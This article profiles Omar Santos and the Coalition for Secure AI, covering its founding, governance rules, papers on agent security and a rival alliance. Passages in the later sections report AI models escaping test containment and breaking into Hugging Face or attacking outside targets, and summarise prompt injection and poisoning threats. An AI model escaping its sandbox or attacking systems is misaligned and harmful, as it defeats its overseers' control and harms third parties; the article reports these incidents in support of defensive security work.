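# Omar Santos and the founding of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)

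## The launch in July 2024 and Santos's part in it

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry body that publishes free guidance and software tools for protecting AI systems against attack. Fourteen companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched it on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a national security and foreign policy conference in Colorado. OASIS Open, a non-profit consortium for technical standards and open-source software, hosts the coalition. Omar Santos, a Distinguished Engineer at the networking company Cisco, has co-chaired the coalition's governing board since the launch.

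Santos was one of the coalition's first officers. It is less clear whether he was also a founder, because the public accounts of how CoSAI came about mostly describe what Google did.

### Santos before CoSAI

Santos has worked at Cisco for more than 25 years, according to Duke University's *Omar Santos*, and directs the company's research on AI security and software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. He also oversees disclosure, which means telling customers about flaws in Cisco's products and how to fix them.

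His best-known work on standards grew out of that job. Santos chairs the committee behind the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard format for the notices in which vendors announce vulnerabilities and fixes. Software can read the format, so a customer's systems can automatically check new notices against the products the customer runs. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Omar Santos* describes the aim as automating the disclosure and management of vulnerabilities. In an undated interview for OASIS Open's *OASIS Board Member Spotlight Series*, Santos said he brought the framework's predecessor to OASIS from ICASI, another industry group, and gave it its present name. So he had already taken one shared security project to OASIS before CoSAI existed.

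Santos was also a director of OASIS, the host organisation, at the time of the launch and for the thirteen months before it. Its members elected him to the board in 2023, when he was a principal engineer whose work at Cisco included "responsible AI" and vulnerability research, according to OASIS Open's *OASIS Welcomes Prominent Board Members from Cisco, Microsoft, and University of Oslo* (2023). McGrath (2023), the consortium's chief operating officer, wrote that the new directors would take their seats on 14 June 2023, for a term ending in 2025. The consortium thanked Santos as an outgoing director in OASIS Open's *Anthropic, EY, and Johns Hopkins APL Executives Elected to OASIS Board* (2025), dated 24 July 2025, and OASIS Open's *Board of Directors* does not list him. His biography in CoSAI's *Leadership Team* still describes him as a board member, which is out of date.

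### OASIS Open and the Open Project format

CoSAI is an Open Project, the format OASIS uses for work that sponsors fund and govern but anyone may contribute to. Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022), one or more organisations must commit to sponsorship dues above a set minimum, name at least one technical contributor and submit a charter to start one. An OASIS administrator then decides whether to approve it.

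Each sponsor may appoint one voting member to the Project Governing Board, which sets the project's overall direction and approves its official releases. Anyone, including people outside the sponsoring companies, may comment on the work or report an error, and anyone who signs a licence agreement may submit text or code. Individuals pay no dues to do this, according to OASIS Open's *Open Projects Program*.

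CoSAI's technical steering committee is a group of experts who rank below the governing board and advise it. The committee is responsible for the project's "overall technical health and direction" and oversees the workstreams, which are standing working groups that each cover one subject.

Two of the rules are directly relevant to Santos. The governing board chooses one or two of its members as chairs, who act as coordinators. They call meetings, run its decision-making, deal with OASIS staff and manage communication with contributors and the public. Each sponsor's seat on the board belongs to the sponsor, so Cisco, which Santos represents, can transfer his seat to another employee.

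### The announcement

OASIS Open (2024) divided the founding companies into two tiers in its press release of 18 July. The premier sponsors, the top tier of paying members, were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. The other founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz. Santos and David LaBianca, a security engineering director at Google, were to co-chair the governing board.

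The Aspen forum draws government officials, military figures, business leaders and journalists, according to CoSAI's *Chainguard joins Coalition for Secure AI with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic* (2024), so the launch there gave the sponsors an audience beyond engineers. According to Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024), Google made the announcement, and Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told a forum event that the coalition was the industry acting together: "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation".

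The founders said they formed CoSAI because developers faced a patchwork of inconsistent security guidelines. The charter limited the coalition's scope to the security of AI systems (CoSAI, 2024). This included attacks such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data, or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a system reads so that it acts against its user's or operator's wishes. The charter excluded misinformation, bias, hateful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as if they were true), along with the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages.

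Work began in three workstreams. The first dealt with the software supply chain, meaning the components and steps that go into a program. Its members were to extend SLSA, an existing framework for recording how software was built, to AI models, so that users could find out who trained a model and whether anyone had tampered with it since. Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer, explained the underlying technique in an episode of the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2024). A developer computes a hash of the model, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Comparing hashes before loading the model reveals any alteration made between training and use. A record of each later step, such as fine-tuning or conversion to another file format, lets an investigator find the step at which a model was compromised.

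The second workstream, on preparing defenders, was to produce a framework to help security teams decide where to invest as AI models made attackers more capable. The third, on governance, was to draw up a classification of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard that organisations could use to judge their own readiness. Under the charter, the founders planned a paper by the end of 2024 surveying the members' expertise and the state of the field in all three areas, and a media event by the first quarter of 2025 to publicise the findings.

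Santos spoke publicly at the launch for both the coalition and his employer, Cisco. He is the only person quoted twice in OASIS Open's press release. As co-chair, he promised to "eliminate redundancy" by working with other organisations, and to speed up the development of AI security standards. As Cisco's representative, he said that the company was very excited "to join forces with other industry leaders". He also announced the launch to Cisco's customers in a company blog post, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)*, which described the coalition's scope and listed all fourteen founding members. He did not claim in the post to have started the coalition.

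### Who founded the coalition

Google has the best claim to having started CoSAI. Two of its security executives, Adkins and Venables (2024), wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had been working "to pull this coalition together over the past year". They presented CoSAI as a follow-up to the Secure AI Framework, a set of security practices that Google had released in 2023. They thought the framework needed a forum where companies could put it into practice together.

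Google's account of its own initiative deserves some suspicion, but Jay White of Microsoft, a competitor, backs up part of it. He recalled on the OpenSSF podcast that he and LaBianca had discussed the idea early in 2024, and that it had excited him at once. LaBianca added that the supply-chain work began in conversations with White, Maruseac and others at Google. Neither man mentioned Santos when describing how the coalition began.

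Google also seems to have supplied much of CoSAI's first agenda. In the notes to an August 2024 episode of Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2024), the hosts wrote that "we have proposed projects for CoSAI" and gave as examples the defender's framework and supply-chain security, two of the three original workstreams. They also wrote that Google had "involved some unexpected folks", namely Microsoft and OpenAI. A year after the launch, Google described its role more modestly in *A summer of security*, writing that it had "worked with industry partners to launch" CoSAI.

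Cisco's place in the lower sponsor tier is only weak evidence against Santos's role in the founding, because a company's tier reflects its level of sponsorship, which need not match its share of the organising. PayPal and Intel were premier sponsors, but the published accounts don't mention either of them organising anything, while Cisco provided a co-chair.

Santos's biographies are more informative about his role. Duke University calls him the "founder and co-chair" of OpenEoX, another OASIS project, but only "Co-Chair" of CoSAI. The biography on CoSAI's leadership page describes him as co-founder of the Red Team Village, a community at the DEF CON hacker conference, and as co-chair of CoSAI. Biographies like these rarely understate their subject's role, so they would probably call Santos CoSAI's founder if he or his colleagues thought of him that way.

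Santos could have mattered more than this suggests. Google's year of preparation coincided almost exactly with his first year as an OASIS director, and he would have been a natural person to ask about hosting a security project because he had brought others to the consortium. However, there is no published account of anyone asking him, and he was not the only candidate. White had joined the OASIS board on the same day as Santos. Daniel Riedel, the founder of GenLab, was also a director, and the members elected Daniel Rohrer of NVIDIA in 2024. After that year's election, four of the eleven directors listed by OASIS Open came from companies that founded CoSAI. Any of the four might have introduced Google to OASIS, or Google might not have needed an introduction.

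His appointment implies some involvement before July. A governing board elects its chairs from among its members, so the sponsors' representatives had presumably chosen Santos before OASIS named him in the press release, and it seems unlikely that they would have picked someone who had only just arrived. But there is no public account of when Cisco joined the preparations, how the representatives chose him, or who wrote the charter, which names no individual authors.

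Santos can thus be called a founding co-chair, but he was a founder only in the loose sense that he represented one of fourteen founding companies. On the available evidence, the initiative was Google's, and LaBianca is the person most closely tied to it.

### How the press received it

Much of the early coverage followed the press release closely. SiliconANGLE (2024) explained the three workstreams and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-funded start-ups building large language models, had signed up. At MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Curran quoted both co-chairs without adding criticism. The Axios reporter was a little more reserved, observing that many of the companies already had their own AI security standards or were writing them. The same report described the group's promise as every company following the same rigorous standards. This went further than the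 charter, in which the founders undertook to develop and share methods but did not say that members had to adopt them.

Other outlets reported sharper doubts. Peter Wood, chief technology officer at Spectrum Search, told ITPro in *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* that large companies writing the guidelines might favour themselves, and that self-regulation could keep out smaller competitors. TechRadar's *What the Coalition for Secure AI means for the AI industry* reported similar fears and questioned whether a coalition made up mostly of large corporations could cover the full range of security problems.

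These worries have some basis, since sponsors hold nearly all the votes on the governing board. The fear that CoSAI will keep out newcomers is harder to justify, because it has no power to regulate anyone and its founders chose licences that let any company, including a start-up, use and adapt its documents and code for free. Wood called transparency vital, and OASIS's rules require public archives of a project's discussions and a published note of each meeting's decisions. These rules are a reasonable answer on paper, but they depend on the people running the project keeping the records properly.

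Five days after the launch, The CFO's *Is the new Coalition for Secure AI just a publicity stunt?* (2024) raised the most pointed objection, that the companies now offering to fix the fragmentation of AI security may have helped to cause it. The objection has some merit. DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024) also remarked that AI developers often kept their safety measures in-house, and the charter did not oblige them to stop. Google's Secure AI Framework and other members' internal work were to remain separate from CoSAI, and each member could choose whether to contribute parts of its own work. Google announced a donation of data from its framework to three CoSAI workstreams, but only in the summer of 2025.

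## The argument for open collaboration, and how it has held up

CoSAI's founders gave the fragmentation of AI security as their reason for working together in the open. Santos made this argument at the launch, in his Cisco blog post and in a quotation in the press release, and the founders made it jointly in the charter.

### The argument

Parts of Santos's post repeat CoSAI's charter with small changes, so they are weak evidence of what he thought independently. In the charter, the founders complained of inconsistent guidelines and wrote that assessing AI risks without agreed methods was hard "for even the most experienced organizations". Santos made both points in nearly the same words, though he counted "implementors" and users among the people affected. He may have helped draft the charter or borrowed from it.

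Santos then argued for cooperation, writing that "security requires collective action" and that individuals, developers and companies all "need to adopt common security standards and best practices". He did not explain why, but the way companies build AI products suggests a reason. A company that builds on another firm's model and a third firm's software inherits the flaws of both, and it can't remove them by securing only its own part.

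Pooling the work should also save effort, which is what Santos meant when he promised in OASIS Open's press release to "eliminate redundancy". If one group writes a good guide to a particular attack, others don't have to write their own.

The last step in the argument is about people outside the large companies. Santos wrote in the Cisco post that practitioners should be able to use advanced protections "without needing to become experts in every facet of AI security". In its charter, CoSAI promised free resources for developers "regardless of their experience or budget", and LaBianca, the other co-chair, spoke of "democratizing" knowledge in the press release.

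The argument is more convincing about the value of free guidance than about reducing fragmentation. A small company gains from a good free guide whether or not anyone else follows it. Fragmentation decreases only if organisations replace their own guidance with the common guidance. Santos wrote that companies need to do this, but CoSAI's charter does not require its members to. A member could help write a common guide and still publish a different one, which would add to the number of documents developers have to read.

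In the same sentence as the call for collective action, Santos wrote that "the best way to secure AI is with AI". This second claim is about which tools defenders should use, and neither claim supports the other. Companies could cooperate on security without using AI for it, or defend themselves with AI without sharing anything.

Santos didn't argue for the claim in the post, but there is now some evidence that AI helps defenders. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a model to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the attack, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. It is much harder to support the claim that AI is the *best* way to secure AI. On the OpenSSF podcast in 2024, LaBianca advised listeners to start with ordinary measures, such as keeping intruders off their machines and controlling access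 between systems, before turning to newer threats. Santos has been more careful elsewhere. In a Cisco post about Foundry, a project meant to help security teams check the flaws that AI models report, he wrote that teams who simply ask a model to "find the bugs" usually get unverifiable output that mixes real insights with invented findings.

### What the coalition protects

The main risks that the charter covers work like this:

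- Model theft: an attacker copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and can then run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Data poisoning: an attacker slips misleading or malicious examples into the training data, so that the model learns a fault or a hidden behaviour.
- Prompt injection: the attacker's hidden instructions can sit in anything the system reads, such as a web page or an email.
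- Extraction of private data: an attacker questions a model until it reproduces confidential material from its training data, or uses its responses to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data.

The founders excluded topics ranging from misinformation and bias to the writing of malware and phishing messages, which they grouped under "the domain of content safety". Leaving out malware and phishing makes some sense, even though they look like security problems, because a model that writes a phishing email for a criminal is doing what its user asked, and nobody has attacked it. The coalition's second workstream prepares security teams for attacks by criminals who use AI, but stopping models from helping those criminals is outside CoSAI's scope.

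CoSAI works to protect AI systems and doesn't judge their outputs or whether their goals are sound. A company could follow all of its guidance and still run a chatbot that gives biased or false answers. This narrow scope probably made the coalition easier to form, since companies that disagree about what a model should be allowed to produce can still agree that it should be protected from theft.

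AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, make this boundary harder to keep. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The models' own behaviour caused the breach, so the incident is much closer to a question about goals than anything in the charter's list is.

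CoSAI has approached agents mainly as something to contain. Its fourth workstream covers the design of secure agent systems, and in August 2026 it published an article headed "Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat". An insider threat is an employee who might misuse legitimate access, and the usual defence is to limit what each person can reach, whatever their motives. CoSAI can give the same advice about agents without explaining why an agent misbehaves. This keeps CoSAI within its charter but leaves others to fix the cause of the misbehaviour.

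### Whether another coalition helps

An obvious objection to CoSAI is that a new group adds more guidance to the large amount that already exists. Omkhar Arasaratnam, who ran the Open Source Security Foundation and hosted its podcast, asked his guests, "why did we need another forum?"

LaBianca replied that existing bodies did "amazing work" in narrow areas. He named four: OpenSSF; the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading AI developers; OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software flaws; and the Cloud Security Alliance, which does similar work for cloud computing. He asked "Where's the glue?" because none of them told an engineering director how to use all their material together.

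His example was the record of a model's origins. Specialists at OpenSSF were working out how to produce one, but an executive wants to make a claim about an entire product, which may combine a model, later fine-tuning and ordinary software. CoSAI could advise on how to combine the records to support that claim, and on what else they should contain, such as which regions the training data was allowed to come from.

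This is a good answer as long as CoSAI mostly connects other people's work. However, LaBianca added that the coalition would also fill other gaps as it found them, and it has since published a good deal of its own guidance, which makes the objection more relevant.

The founders had anticipated the problem in the charter, where they promised to work "wherever possible" with other organisations "to avoid duplication and overlap of efforts". They named OpenSSF, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. Santos gave a slightly different list in his post, adding the US standards agency NIST and the benchmarking group ML Commons. The promise was loose, since the charter left each working group to arrange its own collaborations, topic by topic.

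Open collaboration became more concrete two years later. In its second-year review in July, CoSAI (2026) announced that OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance had joined its technical steering committee. Their representatives can now comment on the coalition's technical plans before its workstreams finish writing, when duplication is easiest to avoid.

CoSAI's claim that their participation "ensures" that the various efforts are aligned is too strong. The committee ranks below the governing board, and CoSAI gave no example of a document that any of the three had merged, dropped or written jointly as a result. Their participation is still the best reply to the objection so far, because the three are among the organisations whose work CoSAI was most likely to duplicate.

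Fragmentation has not gone away. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. The proposal ranked first for cost-effectiveness was a "resource hub", a curated, open collection of trusted security tools, guidance and teaching materials. The participants also wanted common terminology. Some of the authors work for security companies. They disclosed which recommendations might bring their employers business, and the free hub was not one of them.

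A hub of this kind is close to what CoSAI set out to provide in 2024. Either the coalition had not filled the gap or the experts didn't think it had, and both possibilities are discouraging for a body that wanted to bring scattered work together. The hub was not among the experts' ten most important priorities, though, so they seem to have regarded scattered guidance as easy to fix but not as one of the field's most serious problems.

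Some of the fragmentation comes from rules that an industry coalition like CoSAI can't repeal. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), organisations often handle three sets of rules separately: the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk management framework and the EU's AI Act. Security, engineering and legal teams can each end up keeping their own inventories and risk registers. Researchers and NIST have published "crosswalks", documents that show which requirements in one text match those in another. Crosswalks are a more modest remedy than new guidance, and they fit LaBianca's idea of glue rather well.

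CoSAI's sponsors are responsible for another part of the problem. Cisco, Santos's employer, issued the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) seventeen months after the launch. It argued for standardisation and proposed extending two established formats for exchanging information about cyber threats to cover attacks such as model poisoning and prompt injection. But the additions were to follow the categories in Cisco's own framework. The charter allows this, and a company may have good reasons to move faster than a committee can. But it is also what one would expect if every company supported common standards and wanted others to adopt its own.

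### The Open Secure AI Alliance

A harder test came on 27 July 2026, when NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, another industry group that shares free tools for AI security. Its 37 inaugural partners included Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA itself, all founding sponsors of CoSAI, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Amazon, Cohere, Intel and Wiz have since joined, so eight of CoSAI's fourteen founders are now members. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by the time membership passed 120 in early August.

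CoSAI's own sponsors have set up another coalition. The two groups mean different things by "open", so this supports the objection less than it first appears to.

In CoSAI, "open" describes the guidance and who may take part, and sponsors may keep their own models closed. The Open Secure AI Alliance applies the word to the AI itself. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* says, "Open models, weights, and harnesses are foundational to secure AI". Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own machines. A harness is the software around a model that lets it take actions.

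The Alliance's main evidence is the attack on Hugging Face. NVIDIA wrote that closed AI tools could not tell attackers from defenders and blocked essential parts of the investigation, so Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the model was Chinese and that the Trump administration was then considering whether to restrict access to such models. NVIDIA asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

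The incident shows that a closed model's safety filters can obstruct a defender at a critical moment. Open weights may not be the only remedy, since a developer could also give vetted security teams access to a version with fewer restrictions. Releasing weights also carries risks. The Linux Foundation conceded that nobody can control them after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Gene Moody of the software company Action1 told Muncaster that people who run a model on their own hardware can modify or remove its safety controls.

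CoSAI's charter is neutral in this dispute, and the coalition would probably struggle to take a side because its sponsors include both NVIDIA and OpenAI. Like CoSAI, the Alliance shares tools, but it also campaigns for open models, which CoSAI was not set up to do.

The campaign might also explain why the three big developers stayed out. Muncaster reported that their reasons were unclear, but they can't have a general objection to working with these companies. A month earlier, all three had joined Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA in Akrites, an effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software (Linux Foundation, 2026). The Alliance says it is building on Akrites.

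Their absence matters most for the Alliance's first big proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under SAFE, organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The Alliance would then warn those affected, look for recurring failures and publish recommendations based on them. Cisco was one of five companies that led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE. There is demand for something like this. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information and incidents as their second most important priority.

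However, OpenAI and Anthropic would have some of the most useful incidents to report. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models, too, had attacked outside targets during tests. Both companies helped found CoSAI, which published a framework for responding to AI incidents in October 2025, so CoSAI would have been a reasonable place to develop SAFE. The two would at least not duplicate each other, because the framework helps an organisation handle its own incident, while SAFE is meant to pass the lessons on to others.

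Project CodeGuard, a set of security rules for AI coding agents, is a more direct overlap. Cisco donated it to CoSAI in February 2026 (OASIS Open, 2026), and six months later NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* listed it among Cisco's contributions to the Alliance. Offering a free tool through two groups does little harm and may bring it more users. But NVIDIA's list did not mention CoSAI, which is more telling. NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation also left CoSAI out when they launched the Alliance, although both named OpenSSF as a body whose work they would build on. If CoSAI had become the glue that LaBianca described, NVIDIA, one of its premier sponsors, would surely have said how the new group related to it.

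The Alliance's early history supports CoSAI's founders on one point, the choice of a neutral host. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that NVIDIA handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, around five weeks after the launch. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company had largely directed the group, and asked why NVIDIA had not used the foundation from the start. He approvingly quoted the journalist Alan Shimel, who wrote that the project needed "one neutral home". CoSAI has had such a home at OASIS since its first day. The field now has at least two, because the Linux Foundation hosts the Alliance and OpenSSF.

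Santos does not appear to have commented publicly on the Alliance, although Cisco belongs to both groups. He discussed CoSAI at some length on a podcast in February 2025, well before the Alliance existed. Audible's summary of *The Coalition for Secure AI with Omar Santos* (2025) mentions only the coalition's work and its possible effect on cyber defence. Santos later argued for shared ownership in connection with a single tool, Project CodeGuard.

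## What the governing board decides and what CoSAI has published

Santos's formal authority in CoSAI comes from co-chairing its governing board, which chooses the workstreams and oversees the budget. The board's rules therefore determine how much one person or company can do with the coalition.

### Votes on the board

Each sponsor has one vote on the board, and the technical steering committee sends one additional voting member. The committee must choose that member from the seats reserved for people outside the sponsoring companies, so that no sponsor gets two votes (CoSAI, 2024).

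The rules encourage the board to work by consensus, but some decisions need a vote. The thresholds are based on all eligible members, including those who don't vote. OASIS (2020) defines a full majority as more than half of eligible members voting yes. A special majority requires at least two thirds to vote yes and no more than a quarter to vote no. In November 2026 CoSAI listed 44 organisations on the board. If all of them can vote, a full majority is 23 yes votes. A special majority needs at least 30, and 12 no votes defeat the motion even if the other 32 members vote yes.

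A full majority of the board can choose or remove a chair and change most of the charter. The board needs a special majority to approve a Project Specification (a technical document that can go on to become an OASIS Standard), to add a licence the project doesn't already use, or to amend the charter's scope, which OASIS Open allows it only to clarify or narrow. The scope formally limits only documents on the path to becoming standards, so the board could probably approve an ordinary paper on a subject outside it.

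As co-chair, Santos has a coordinating role and little power of his own. He can keep an electronic ballot open for longer than the minimum of seven days, but he cannot approve a paper, amend the charter or appoint maintainers, the editors who control what goes into the project's repositories. A full majority of the board can remove him at any time. His influence probably comes mostly from the agenda, which OASIS assigns to the chairs in its handbook for Open Projects. If the post of chair falls vacant, the board must stop all other business until it chooses a new one.

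### How a draft becomes a publication

An engineer whose company doesn't sponsor CoSAI can propose an addition to one of CoSAI's papers, such as a section on a new kind of attack. The engineer signs a contributor licence agreement, and the employer also signs if the work is on its behalf. The engineer then submits the text to the workstream's public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. For major changes, CoSAI asks for a comment period of at least seven working days. Its working groups mostly use "lazy consensus", meaning a proposal passes if nobody objects.

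Finished papers go through a review process instead of lazy consensus. Once the contributors agree that a paper is ready, the workstream's leads ask the steering committee and the governing board to review it at the same time, for five days. The steering committee must then approve it by a full majority. Finally, the board opens a three-to-five-day call for consensus and may hold a formal vote if someone requests one.

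OASIS's general rules also require the board to give all contributors 14 days' notice before it starts deciding on an official release, a requirement that isn't in CoSAI's own procedure. Even if the notice period runs alongside the other reviews, an official release should therefore take at least 17 days after the workstream finishes.

### Whether sponsors steer the agenda

The engineer in this example pays nothing and could go on to lead a workstream or become a maintainer, since neither role requires sponsorship. A sponsor's seat on the board requires annual dues, which CoSAI's *Join Us* lists as $70,000 for premier sponsors and $1,300 to $31,500 for general sponsors, depending on their size and type.

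Premier sponsors' higher dues give them the right to a seat on the steering committee, which CoSAI's governance document otherwise guarantees only to founding sponsors. They also get more publicity, and OASIS lets them direct $20,000 of their dues to extra services if the board agrees. They don't get an extra vote on the board.

Critics at the launch worried that large companies would write the guidance to suit themselves. The rules give sponsors a lot of control over what CoSAI studies. Sponsors' representatives set the workstreams, fill the steering committee's non-sponsor seats and can remove its chairs. CoSAI's recruitment page presents sponsorship partly as marketing, a way for companies to attract customers by promoting uses of their products on its website. About a dozen of the organisations on the board in November 2026 are young companies that sell AI security products or services.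 They would all benefit from guidance to monitor AI agents more closely, even if that advice is sound.

Several safeguards exist against this besides the public archives that OASIS requires. Anyone shut out of a meeting can appeal to the consortium. Maintainers may mark a contribution as outdated but can't delete it. A specification approved by the board may not name one company's product as the preferred way to implement it, and sponsors on the board give up the right to enforce patents that anyone would need to infringe to follow the specification.

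These rules protect fairly well against one company taking over. They protect much less against an interest that most sponsors share, because outsiders can see in the public archive which subjects the board has chosen but can't vote on them. The board includes five universities and research institutes, which qualify for the lowest dues, but they hold only about a ninth of the seats.

### Changes in membership

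CoSAI had 14 founding sponsors in July 2024 and 45 partner organisations by late June 2025, when Palo Alto Networks and Snyk joined as premier sponsors, according to EIN Presswire's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025). Three weeks later, OASIS reported "more than 45" partners in *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025).

CoSAI seems to have grown little after its first anniversary. SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* put the membership at more than 40, and the board had 44 organisations in November 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a sponsor may leave its board seat empty.

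The membership has changed more. Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI, Snyk and Zscaler, all security vendors, were among the eleven premier sponsors in July 2025 but were no longer on the board list by November 2026. Meta and the health insurer Humana had joined the premier tier, which then had nine sponsors. Intel, a founding premier sponsor, had moved down to the general tier. All but two of the fourteen founders, Chainguard and Wiz, were still on the board.

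Huawei, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, is now a general sponsor and has the same vote as Google or Microsoft. Its sponsorship fits the coalition's claim to be open to everyone. It may make some subjects harder to discuss, though there is no public sign of a dispute.

It is unclear whether Santos still has a co-chair. In July 2026, CoSAI's GitHub page listed David LaBianca of Google as his co-chair. But in November, CoSAI's leadership page gave the title only to Santos and listed Amanda Walker as Google's representative, as it had in July.

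The leadership page is probably right about LaBianca. Chairs must sit on the board, Google has only one seat, and the steering committee can't give its seat to a sponsor's employee. If Walker holds Google's seat, LaBianca can no longer be a chair. CoSAI does not appear to have announced LaBianca's departure or a successor, so Santos may now chair the board alone, which the rules allow. The page still lists Santos as "co-chair", but it also still lists him as an OASIS director, so its titles are weak evidence.

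### The first papers

CoSAI missed its charter's end-of-2024 deadline for three survey papers. It announced the supply-chain paper on 26 June 2025 and the one on preparing defenders on 17 July, both about half a year late. The third, on governance, has no clear publication date, and neither anniversary review mentioned it.

Google donated some of the governance workstream's material. OASIS announced in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (16 September 2025) that the donation included a "Risk Map", which sets out where security risks arise in an AI system and how to reduce them. The map overlaps with the classification of risks and controls that the founders had promised. A group within the workstream now maintains and develops the map.

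CoSAI has since become more punctual. In its July 2026 review, it said three more publications were "coming soon", and it had announced all three by 5 October.

### Guidance for AI agents

CoSAI's best-known work is on agents. CoSAI (2025) introduced three principles for designing them securely in July of that year.

The first is that people should govern agents and be accountable for them. CoSAI wants companies to decide in advance what data an agent may use, which actions are off limits, and how risky a task must be before a person reviews it. It does not want a person to approve every action, because constant approvals slow an agent down and give reviewers "control fatigue", which makes the check a formality. A system that summarises news articles needs lighter controls than one that makes payments. Developers and users should also agree on who is accountable for what before they choose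 a model.

The second principle is that agents should be bounded and resilient. Nobody can predict exactly how an agent will carry out a task, so CoSAI recommended strict limits on the data, tools and computing power an agent can access. Designers should also plan what the agent does when it fails. Depending on the risk, it might halt or fall back on a few predictable functions.

The third principle is that agents should be transparent and verifiable. A company should be able to confirm that it is running the system it approved, and should keep tamper-proof logs of the agent's inputs, plans, tool use and outputs. CoSAI also recommended using AI to monitor these logs, because an attack through an agent may move too fast for human analysts.

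A later incident has made the second and third principles look sensible. In August 2026 CoSAI recounted a case from Anthropic's safety report on its model Mythos Preview, in which the model escaped from its container, the isolated environment meant to hold it. A researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email, before any alert had reached him.

The principles are broad, however, and left some of the hardest problems for later work, including how an agent can prove whose instructions it is carrying out. That became a central question in CoSAI's January 2026 paper on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. MCP lets a model search a company's files or send a message through any compatible program, but each connection also gives attackers another route for prompt injection.

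The paper sorted nearly 40 threats into 12 categories and proposed controls for every layer of an MCP system. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and a colleague from CoSAI presented it in 2026 at RSAC, a large security conference. Most of the questions they received afterwards were about identity and permission, especially delegation.

When an employee asks an agent to prepare a report, the agent may hand part of the job to a second agent, which may call on a third. After five such steps, the program that holds the data receives only a request from the last agent in the chain. If every agent carries the employee's full credentials, one compromised agent exposes everything the employee can access. If each agent uses its own credentials, the program can't determine whether the employee was entitled to the data.

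CoSAI published a paper on identity and access for agents in April 2026 and a second version of its MCP guidance in September. It said organisations could audit their systems against the new version. This would be an improvement, because a company can learn from a list of threats but can't easily use one to show that it has dealt with them.

Its other main papers cover signing AI models so that users can detect tampering (September 2025), responding to AI incidents (October 2025), groups of agents working together (March 2026) and dividing responsibility when an AI system causes harm (May 2026). In autumn 2026 it added a paper on "zero trust" (checking every request, whoever makes it) and a model for judging how much assurance a company needs about where its AI components come from.

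### Evidence of use

There is much less evidence that organisations use this guidance. The clearest statement comes from Manish Garg, managing director of the technology company VE3, who said in OASIS's anniversary release that CoSAI's work had "deeply influenced" his company's approach to AI security and shaped its internal practices. VE3 sponsors CoSAI and Garg sits on the board, so he had a reason to praise it. Neither of CoSAI's anniversary reviews named an organisation outside its membership that had adopted any of its papers.

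Other signs show interest at most. CoSAI reported that more than 70 people attended a breakfast panel on agent security during RSAC 2026, where Santos was one of the speakers, and 37.5% of them came from outside the sponsoring organisations. In July 2026, the GitHub repository for the agents workstream had about 120 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, and 40 copies made by other users. It was the most popular of the six repositories CoSAI featured. These numbers are small for a coalition with such large members, although people can read and apply a paper without visiting GitHub.

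### The strategic update of September 2025

In a September 2025 strategic update, some members of the governing board set out a more dramatic view of the future. CoSAI (2025) did not name them and said the update did not represent the views of all members, so there is no basis for attributing it to Santos, though he may have contributed.

The board members made several forecasts:

- AI would write 80 to 90% of the code at the leading AI labs by the end of 2025.
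- Within 18 months, a "moderately motivated teenager" with $100 of access to AI models could carry out the most sophisticated cyberattack imaginable.
- Within 12 to 18 months, companies would work with "virtual collaborators", AI systems with lasting memory that were nearly indistinguishable from human colleagues for most practical purposes.
- Security teams would build their own tools with AI, and the market for commercial security software would shrink sharply. They gave no date for this.

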